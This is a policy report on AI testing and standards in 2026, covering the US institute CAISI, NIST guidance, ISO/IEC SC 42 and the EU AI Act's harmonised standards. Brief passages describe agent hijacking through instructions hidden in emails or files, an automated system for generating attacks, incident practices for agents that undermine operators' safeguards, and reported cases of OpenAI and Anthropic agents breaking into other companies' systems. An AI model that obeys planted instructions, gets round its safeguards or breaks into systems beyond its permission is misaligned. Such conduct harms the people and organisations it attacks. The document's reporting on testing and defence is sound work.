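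NIST accepted public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Anyone could send one, which makes the process more open than ISO's in that respect, but NIST's staff alone decide what to do with the comments. The result is best-practice guidance, but the Network has already based its own guidance on the draft. Two related documents cover statistical models for evaluations (NIST AI 800-3) and the monitoring of AI after release (NIST AI 800-4). NIST says the institute drew on workshops with practitioners and a literature review for the second. The agency also prepares "zero drafts", early texts intended for standards bodies.

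*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the institute has started a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another's systems. In January 2026 the institute published a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, asking the public which security threats are specific to agents, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can access. It received about 400 responses. NIST planned to publish guidelines on agent security, and the institute held a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools.

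The institute's experiments show why agent security is hard to standardise. One danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. To study this, the institute built a replica of a common office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic AI-written files. It then built a system that invents attacks, keeps the more successful ones and improves on them, to measure how much effort breaking a model takes. NIST reported that ordinary security benchmarks often overestimate a model's resistance to attackers who adapt in this way. A standard containing a fixed list of attacks would have the same weakness, so a useful one would probably have to specify how much effort testers should put into breaking the model.

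According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads on AI standards policy at NIST, acknowledged the delay in May 2026. He said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure and evaluate older systems that make predictions from data, which most organisations still use. At the same event, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said it had been difficult to involve a wide range of professions because discussions became too technical for many of them to follow. Public comment does not solve this problem, because a hospital manager who is free to respond to a notice about agent security may not know what to write.

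Government purchasing could make this voluntary guidance mandatory for some suppliers. The institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. A federal contract could require a supplier to follow NIST AI 800-2 even though no standards body has approved it.

### Ten practices for AI incidents

In October 2026 the institute, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. Executive Gov reports that the practices apply when an agent undermines its operator's rules or safeguards without being instructed to. They fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices advise developers,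 for example, to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

The document came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in mid-July, according to the company's incident report. The document appeared about three months later, while an average ISO standard takes about three years.

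But government guidance can be produced quickly in an emergency when the groundwork has already been done, and the agencies had earlier work to build on in July. A year before, the AI Action Plan had called for NIST to include AI in established methods of incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026), who work in the laboratory and the institute respectively, presented the problem on 14 May. NIST invited companies and researchers to a workshop on AI incident management to discuss a high-level roadmap for standards and practices. The finished text also builds on NIST's existing guide to cyber security incidents. Counted from the Action Plan, the work took about 15 months.

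The agencies consulted more widely than the UK institute does when it changes a test, but less widely than a standards body would. Members of one task group in NIST's consortium of outside organisations reviewed the practices, which was probably enough to catch technical errors. Developers in other countries had no vote, and neither did the companies whose systems an escaped agent might attack. Outsiders can at least compare a developer's conduct with the practices, although no agency is responsible for enforcing them.

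### Testing under agreements

The institute gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

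Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of putting rapid innovation first. The political tone did change, but the testing had continued since the Biden years. By the time of the announcement, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen.

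Under these agreements, the institute can test models before and after release and share the results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives the terms of service that normally forbid users to attack its model. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Otherwise the model might refuse a dangerous question about chemistry, and the tester wouldn't learn whether it could have answered. For national security purposes, the institute wants to know what the model can do if someone gets past the safeguards.

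Some of this work takes place in classified settings. The institute chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brings in specialists from the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The institute knows how to test AI but needs help from people who know, for instance, which details of a weapon's design are sensitive. TRAINS passes its findings to the national security agencies that need them. Because the material is secret, the knowledge behind these tests can enter public standards only after heavy editing.

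The institute also works with the UK institute, and in July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release. The testers used The Last Ones, the British simulation of a corporate network, with the same 100-million-token limit as the Mythos tests. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

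A second test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. This gap is more convincing than the difference in completed network attacks, which rests on only ten attempts by Kimi K3. The two institutes called their results preliminary and said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a few tests. They still used the same test method in two countries without a standard, because they shared the software and trusted each other.

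### Directors and publications

The institute had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director.

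In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new presidential order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo. In his letter of 30 June, Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute had warned companies about insecure models through its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

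The institute still published some assessments during the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, found that this Chinese model, whose files anyone can download, was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier. It also found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. Both reports compare Chinese models with American ones. The Action Plan specifically asks NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, so officials may have made an exception for them. In August, Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports.

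A selective halt to publication somewhat weakens the case for housing the institute in a standards agency. If the institute cannot publish what it learns from testing the leading American models, NIST's own standards staff may still benefit, but committee members elsewhere have to trust the staff's account of the findings. Security is a good reason to withhold details of a dangerous capability, but it does not explain why a report on a Chinese model's hacking skills is safe to publish and an equivalent report on an American model is not. Commercial confidentiality might explain the difference, since American developers provide unreleased models under agreement and Chinese developers generally do not.

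### A framework that only some companies can read

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber-attacks. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials. The three agencies must consult NIST's director, among others, about the design of the process, but the order does not mention the institute.

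The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a company can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order bars the government from using this section to require a licence or approval for new models.

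The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, Semafor reported, and officials went through it with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials did not intend to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News noted that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

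Few other details are public. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the institute's existing agreements would give a fair idea of what it will contain. The meetings also covered open-source models, and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. Axios could not establish which partners would get early access, or whether they would include any foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose institute has already found that it cannot count on access to American models.

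The White House has the same good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret as the safety institutes have for their test questions. Publishing the rules on confidentiality, the length of access or the procedure for choosing partners seems much less likely to do harm. A company that officials did not invite has to decide whether to join the scheme without having read it. The framework also cannot serve as a technical standard until it is published.

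On 29 September the White House added a voluntary public accord between Trump and leading AI companies. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to prevent their systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the executives also agreed to establish voluntary standards for AI. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor any of these commitments.

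A designer's intentions are weak criteria for an audit, because a company could design a model with poor safeguards and an auditor could truthfully report that it worked as intended. NIST's guidance or an ISO standard could supply independent criteria, if the companies agreed to use them. Without shared criteria, auditors could check each company in a different way, and the public could not compare the results.

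### Money and the White House

The institute has very little money for this work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News published on 8 November, put the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's. In July, Transformer had reported a budget of about $15 million for the year and said that the UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the US institute is spreading over two years. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

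The regular budget is therefore the same as in 2024/25, although the institute now has testing agreements with five companies instead of two. The gap with Britain will probably widen, because the UK government promised an extra £120 million in October. The OpenAI and Anthropic system cards that list vulnerabilities found by the UK institute list none found by the US institute, which suggests that more money might improve results as well as capacity. However, the US institute may have confidentially reported problems that the companies chose not to list.

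Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that officials had recently asked the institute's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff. The director of national intelligence heads the force, and none of the other leaders Trump named comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

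Critics fear that political officials could alter the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such a role. The danger is greater for a testing body than for most government offices because its results are useful only if people believe them. A foreign regulator or standards committee might reasonably discount a favourable report on an American model if it thought the White House had approved the text.

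Others think closeness to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. Its recent experience gives this view some support. The institute had apparently tested one of the two Anthropic models only days before the government restricted their export in June. Yet its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, because nobody with power was paying attention to them. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

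But the events of 2026 give more support to the critics. Distance from the White House did not protect Burns, and the administration restricted the institute's publications months before anyone reported the new arrangement. An informal reporting line gives officials more opportunities to intervene, but it does not guarantee the institute money or that officials will listen to it. The optimists will have a better case if the new arrangement brings a larger budget and the institute resumes publishing assessments of American models.

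Congress could make the institute harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the institute's present tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill also calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST for another part of the Commerce Department. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the institute, move it out of NIST and make it responsible for licensing the private organisations that audit AI developers. Leaving NIST could give the institute more authority over testing, but would also separate its testers from the colleagues who take American proposals to standards bodies.

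## How the global ISO/IEC committee writes AI standards

NIST's experts take some of their AI proposals to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, where the United States has to persuade dozens of other countries to support them. A test method that this committee approves has broader support than any safety institute can offer, often including rivals such as the United States and China. But by 2026 SC 42 had published only a general overview in its main series on AI testing, and its documents on red-teaming and generative AI were still in preparation.

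### Members and officers

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 and has grown quickly. In December 2020, its page on ISO's website listed 31 participating and 16 observing members. It had published six standards and was working on 22. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing members for September 2025, with 40 published documents and 61 active projects. More than 800 experts contribute to its work.

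Each country has one vote, shared by everyone its national committee represents, according to Digital Watch's *International Electrotechnical Commission*, a profile based on the IEC's description of itself. A British chipmaker, university and consumer group, for example, have to agree on a British position before a ballot.

Wael William Diab, an American, will chair SC 42 until the end of 2027. ANSI, the private organisation that represents the United States at ISO, runs the secretariat. Irish, Japanese, Chinese and American experts lead the five main working groups. Two British experts, Adam Smith and Stuart Reid, lead the testing group that SC 42 shares with the ISO/IEC committee on software engineering. Britain therefore has a prominent role in international work on AI testing through its national standards body, although the UK institute has no formal role.

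China also puts considerable effort into international AI standards. Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* reports that, in November 2026, the country's market regulator said China had led the development of 78 of them. Twenty-nine cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular industries. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) described this as a shift from active participation to leadership. The regulator's total includes unfinished projects and work outside SC 42, so it does not show China's share of the committee's output.

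Developing countries make up about a third of SC 42's members, compared with more than three quarters of ISO's. The Singapore government expected just over 35 of the 75 national bodies at the plenary meeting it hosted in April 2026, although countries that stay away can still vote on drafts. MLex reported that officials there called for more participation from emerging economies. The hosts also arranged training for other South-East Asian countries and a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries.

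### From proposal to publication

A project starts with a formal proposal, usually from a national body. Liaison organisations, which take part without a vote, can also propose one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed a project that SC 42 later adopted.

According to BIS, India's national standards body, experts in a working group write a working draft if most member countries approve the proposal. The secretariat then sends all members a committee draft, followed by a Draft International Standard and a Final Draft International Standard. At each of these stages, the national mirror committees decide their countries' responses.

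The committee draft is mainly for collecting comments and finding out how far members agree. The two later drafts go to formal ballots. Under ISO's long-standing rule, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. This means only a sizeable group of countries can block a text.

SC 42's plenary meetings mostly decide what the committee will work on and who will do it. They tend to reach wider agreement than these rules require. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions, which passed unanimously unless otherwise noted.

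When a subject is still developing, SC 42 can publish a technical specification instead of a full international standard. A specification needs only one formal ballot on the finished text. The committee can also publish a technical report, which contains information but sets no requirements.

ISO sets target times for new projects. In April 2026, for example, it put a neighbouring committee's proposed framework for security evaluation on a 36-month track (ISO, 2026). SC 42's meeting records, summarised by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and its business plan show how long some of its projects took. Times in the table run from the meeting at which SC 42 approved a project or agreed to put the proposal to a ballot.

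| Document | Start | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explaining AI decisions | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791, treatment of unwanted bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
| ISO/IEC 42006, rules for certification bodies | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |
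| ISO/IEC TR 20226, environmental sustainability | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |

Five of the six projects in the table took about three years, so the usual estimate for an ISO standard seems to hold for AI. The sample is small and leaves out unfinished projects, which probably makes SC 42 look faster than it is. The shorter route for technical specifications made little visible difference. One of the two specifications took 36 months, and the other, on explaining AI decisions, took nearly five years.

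National bodies normally review an international standard within five years of its publication and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. The first regular review of ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore due by about the end of 2028.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

SC 42 began preparing ISO/IEC 42001 a year before it approved the project. At a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019, it created an advisory group on a management standard for AI. ISO requires a special justification for new management standards, and SC 42 approved a study for this purpose in April 2020. It approved the project plan in October 2020 and gave the drafting to its working group on foundational standards. In autumn 2022 it classed the draft as "horizontal", meaning that other committees could build on it for their own industries. The standard came out in December 2023.

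ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, two years into the drafting of ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers management processes, which a company needs whatever model it builds, so the committee could publish it a year later without first agreeing on how to test a chatbot. A standard that listed tests for particular kinds of model might have needed extensive rewriting.

The rules for certifying companies came later, in July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 set out the competence and procedures that certification bodies need. For the previous 19 months, auditors had only the general rules for certifying management systems, which were not written for AI. The new standard should make certificates from different auditors more comparable.

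A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an independent auditor found a working management system that met the standard. If a developer says it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before release, the auditor can check that someone is responsible for the testing, that staff follow the procedure and that managers act on the results. This is useful evidence, because a developer without such a procedure could easily overlook a serious problem.

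The certificate does not show that the developer's latest model is safe. The auditor does not repeat the tests, and the standard sets no limit on how much help a model may give an attacker. Two certified companies could therefore use tests of very different quality. The certificate was also not enough for the EU AI Act, because the Act sets requirements for individual AI systems.

A certificate for the organisation can remain valid when the company releases a new model. Test results can go out of date much faster, as the UK institute found with Claude Mythos Preview. A buyer who wants to know about both the company and its product needs an audit of the management system and a recent test of the model. SC 42 has also started work on certifying AI systems, through a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

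### The 42119 series on testing

SC 42 is developing its main testing guidance as a series called ISO/IEC 42119. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), an article from the certification company SGS, explains that the series should work alongside ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation, while the testing series applies to its AI systems.

Part 2, an overview of testing AI systems, was the first part published on testing in general. It came out in November 2025 and has 34 pages, according to iTeh's sales listing, *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025). Part 2 adapts existing software testing methods to AI and covers data quality, models and ways to focus testing on the greatest risks. Because it applies to every kind of AI, it gives no specific method for testing a chatbot.

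Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026) lists it as a late draft, and the ".2" in the number suggests that the committee needed a second version. SC 42 put a proposal with the same title to a ballot in April 2022. This is probably the same project, which would have taken about four years so far.

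The red-teaming document, Part 7, is more directly relevant to the safety institutes. The project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing from the Serbian standards body, ISS. The text will define terms, help testers identify risks and lines of attack, and set out how to plan and run an exercise. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN's project page, also titled *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. Neither listing names a lead country, although the British-led joint group on testing is responsible for the work.

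Singapore leads Part 8, on generative AI systems that take text and produce text. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release for the April plenary, called it the first international standard of its kind. It will cover red-teaming and benchmarking. Part 8 was already an approved work item in January 2026 and, at the committee's usual pace, will be ready in about 2028.

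*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a public consultation page from the British Standards Institution (BSI), reproduces the proposal for Part 8. The proposal describes current methods as fragmented and inconsistent, and calls for results that others can reproduce and compare. But it is unusually explicit that the planned document will describe the aims and coverage of a good assessment without fixing numbers such as the minimum number of prompts.

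This choice should keep the document useful for longer, because a sensible minimum in 2026 might be far too low by 2028. It also leaves much of the comparison problem unsolved. Two testers could follow Part 8, choose different token budgets or numbers of attempts, and reach different conclusions about the same model. If the finished document requires testers to report these choices, readers would at least know where to look for the reason.

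Part 8 is also narrower in scope than the institutes' work. It covers attacks through prompts but not others, such as corrupting a model's training data. It focuses on text-to-text systems, so it suits chatbots and summarising tools better than agents that use software to break into a network.

### How safety institutes take part

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, so no AI safety institute has a seat of its own. None is among the 28 outside organisations that ISO lists as liaisons either. The list includes the OECD, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. It also includes the European Commission, whose AI Office does some of the same work as a safety institute. The Commission can follow and comment on SC 42's drafts but cannot vote.

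An institute can take part through its country's delegation, and Singapore is the clearest example. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind Singapore's AI Safety Institute, announced Part 8 jointly with the government's standards body. Part 8 builds on the agency's testing tools and guidance. The press release mentions the institute as part of Singapore's work on trustworthy AI but does not say whether the institute's staff wrote any of the proposal.

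American testers have a similar route through NIST. In Britain and most other countries, the institute would have to persuade the national standards body to nominate institute staff. SC 42 publishes the names of its officers but not of its 800 experts, so some institute employees may already be drafting standards as members of national delegations.

The institutes' published methods have reached the committee more visibly. The proposal for Part 8 cites the Japanese institute's guide to red-teaming and joint tests that the Network ran in November 2024 and February 2025. It also refers to the British toolkit Inspect and the Singaporean testing tool Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The drafters can therefore start from methods that governments have already tried, although national delegations can still reject them.

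Institute staff also meet the committee's experts informally. During the Singapore plenary, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI Safety Institute spoke at a public event on regional standards, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026). Jesse Dunietz of NIST joined another panel with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's Alibaba. Such events help people exchange ideas but give speakers no say over drafts. Several proposals would give institutes a more formal role in SC 42.

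### The Seoul standards summit

The heads of ISO, IEC and ITU set out their own priorities for AI standards on 2 December 2025 at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul, about a year and a half after governments held their AI summit in the same city. South Korea's standards agency hosted the two-day event, which had more than 300 participants from 65 countries. The three bodies issued a joint Seoul Statement there, which ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) summarised.

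The three organisations promised to take account of "socio-technical dimensions" when they develop standards, meaning how people and institutions use a technology as well as how it works. They also promised to learn more about how standards affect human rights, to build a more inclusive community around AI standards, and to help governments and companies work together on training people. These commitments address a weakness, because a committee of engineers can easily miss how a system might harm people who never use it.

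None of the four commitments deals with testing the most advanced models, working with safety institutes or publishing standards faster. Wider participation could lengthen discussions, since more people will have objections to settle. The announcement gives no deadlines or budget. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) described the audience as "personally invited", which is normal for a summit but somewhat at odds with a promise of inclusion. The statement is best read as a plan to make standards more legitimate, and it leaves the problem of speed to the committees.

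### Breadth, speed and access

SC 42's supporters can point out that, unlike the institutes, it lets delegations from China, the United States, Europe and dozens of smaller countries comment on the same draft under a procedure they know in advance. A company that sells in many countries has a better chance of using one test report everywhere if the test method comes from such a committee. A regulator in a country without a safety institute can also use the method without having to trust the British or American government.

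Critics can reply that standards written this way may arrive too late. SC 42's plans for 2025 include some timely work, such as data management for AI agents, which one working group wanted to tackle within a year. But another group listed artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, among possible topics five or more years away. The committee has also started a project on reporting AI incidents. At its usual pace, the result will appear years after the American agencies' ten incident practices of October 2026.

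A slow process does less harm to management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and shared definitions, which age fairly well, than to a detailed test of hacking skills, which can become outdated within months as models improve. SC 42's decision to keep numbers out of Part 8 is consistent with this difference, but someone else will have to supply the numbers and keep them current.

Industry's influence is harder to measure. The business plan does not break down the 800 experts by employer, but companies are prominent. David Filip, who leads the working group on trustworthiness for Ireland, works for the Irish research centre of the Chinese technology company Huawei. A multinational can place staff on several national mirror committees and argue its case in more than one country.

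Company engineers often understand the systems best, and a standard that developers cannot follow would be of little use. Each employer still has to convince the other members of a national committee, and then other countries have to agree. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation are liaisons to SC 42, which gives consumers and workers access to its drafts but no vote.

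The price of the finished texts adds to this imbalance. DIN's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025) gives a price of at least €182 for the 34-page overview of testing, or more than €5 a page. An AI developer will hardly notice the cost, but it may well put off a student, a small charity or a journalist who wants to check a company's claim against the standard, especially since the overview refers readers to other standards they may also have to buy. NIST's guidance and the UK institute's Inspect software are free.

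Without the income from sales, the standards bodies might depend more on governments or large companies. Making some documents free is a partial remedy. In April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to do this for ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on AI concepts and terminology. BSI also let the public read and comment on the proposal for Part 8 online without paying. Free definitions and proposals help people follow the debate, but people can't use them to check whether a test met the final requirements, which matters most when a law relies on the standard.

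## Europe's harmonised standards for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, runs critical infrastructure or helps the police. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, but it does not say how accurate a tool for ranking job applicants has to be. Harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to provide the technical detail.

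A company that follows a harmonised standard can gain a legal advantage that neither an ISO standard nor a safety institute's report offers on its own. But the first harmonised standard for the AI Act gained legal force only in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission first asked for it, and by then the EU had postponed the requirements it supports.

### From a request to a legal presumption

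Since 1985, EU legislators have written the "essential requirements" for a type of product, and standards bodies have supplied the technical details. The European Commission explained the main steps of this process for AI in February 2026, when it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
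2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft in JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out for public enquiry. National members vote on it, and anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The committee revises the text, and the national members hold a formal vote on the result.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission assesses whether it matches the Act and the request.
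6. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
7. From then on, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Lawyers call the last step the presumption of conformity. It shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards. Suppose a regulator suspects that a company trained its recruitment software on unsuitable data. If the company followed a cited standard on data quality, the regulator has to prove that the data break the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses its own method has to convince the regulator that the method is good enough.

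The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex to each standard maps its clauses to the law. A company can follow part of a standard and get the presumption for that part, according to the European Commission's 2025 request. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

JTC 21 has a wider membership than the EU. CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. British experts can therefore help write standards for the AI Act, even though it was never law in Britain, which left the EU before the Act was adopted. Each member must adopt finished European standards as national standards without changing them.

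The Commission has often relied on outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, but its own staff assess those for the AI Act, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and suitable for demonstrating compliance objectively. The planned ISO/IEC guidance on testing generative AI would probably have difficulty meeting these criteria, because it lets the tester make choices such as the minimum number of prompts.

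### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work. A system that follows these specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. The Commission decides on the text after consulting others, whereas harmonised standards require national delegations to agree with one another. A company that departs from the specifications has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

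The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was concerned about the delay but was not planning any common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and it would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards deficient. Guidance would help companies understand the law but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

The Commission said it preferred the standards process because that process brings together current technical knowledge and the agreement of industry and society. It probably also had too few people to write technical specifications itself. About a dozen officials had been enough to review JTC 21's drafts, but writing specifications for ten subjects is a much larger job. The option of writing them still gives the Commission some leverage, since members of JTC 21 know that they could lose control of the text if they fail to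 agree.

### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission issued its first request in May 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the committee began work on standards for a law whose text could still change. The Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025.

In February 2025, two months before that deadline, Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. A committee can correct a missing detail fairly quickly, but disagreements about which standard should cover what tend to affect several drafts at once.

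In June 2025 the Commission repealed its first request and replaced it with decision C(2025)3871, known to the standards bodies as M/613, which tied the work to the final text of the Act. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

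By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the key standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, but most high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. Companies would therefore have had to comply for months before the standards explaining how to do so were available.

The EU resolved this conflict by postponing the duties. The amending law, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026. Its recitals refer to "the delayed preparation of standards". According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for AI in listed sensitive uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The delays are 16 months and one year, respectively.

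The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. They also avoid giving members of JTC 21 a reason to stall, since a company that disliked the rules could have delayed them by raising objections in committee. But the duties could again begin before the standards are ready.

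The delay also weakens the protection the Act gives people, because systems already in service when the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to meet them from its first day.

### EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal force

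Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to have a documented quality management system. The company needs a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for designing and testing its systems, and rules for managing data. It must also monitor systems after their sale, report serious incidents and specify which managers are responsible for what.

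EN 18286 turns these duties into requirements that a company can follow and an auditor can check. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales listing, reproduces part of the draft that went to public enquiry. The draft unusually defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. Its chapters cover a system's development from the first idea to its use by customers, along with suppliers, changes to the system and the reporting of serious incidents.

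The draft also has an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights. A maker of recruitment software might use it to decide how to ask job applicants about the effects of automated screening. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance, and a company can conform to the standard without following it.

Sources give different dates for EN 18286 because they refer to different events. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records its adoption on 12 July and its application from 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es, a Spanish engineering site, reported the Commission's 19 October announcement of the citation in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

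| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Date on the public enquiry draft | iTeh Standards |
| 11 June 2026 | Vote on formal approval closes | iTeh Standards |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce its publication | CEN-CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard applies after its citation | Digital Policy Alert |
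| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the citation | Ingenieros.es |

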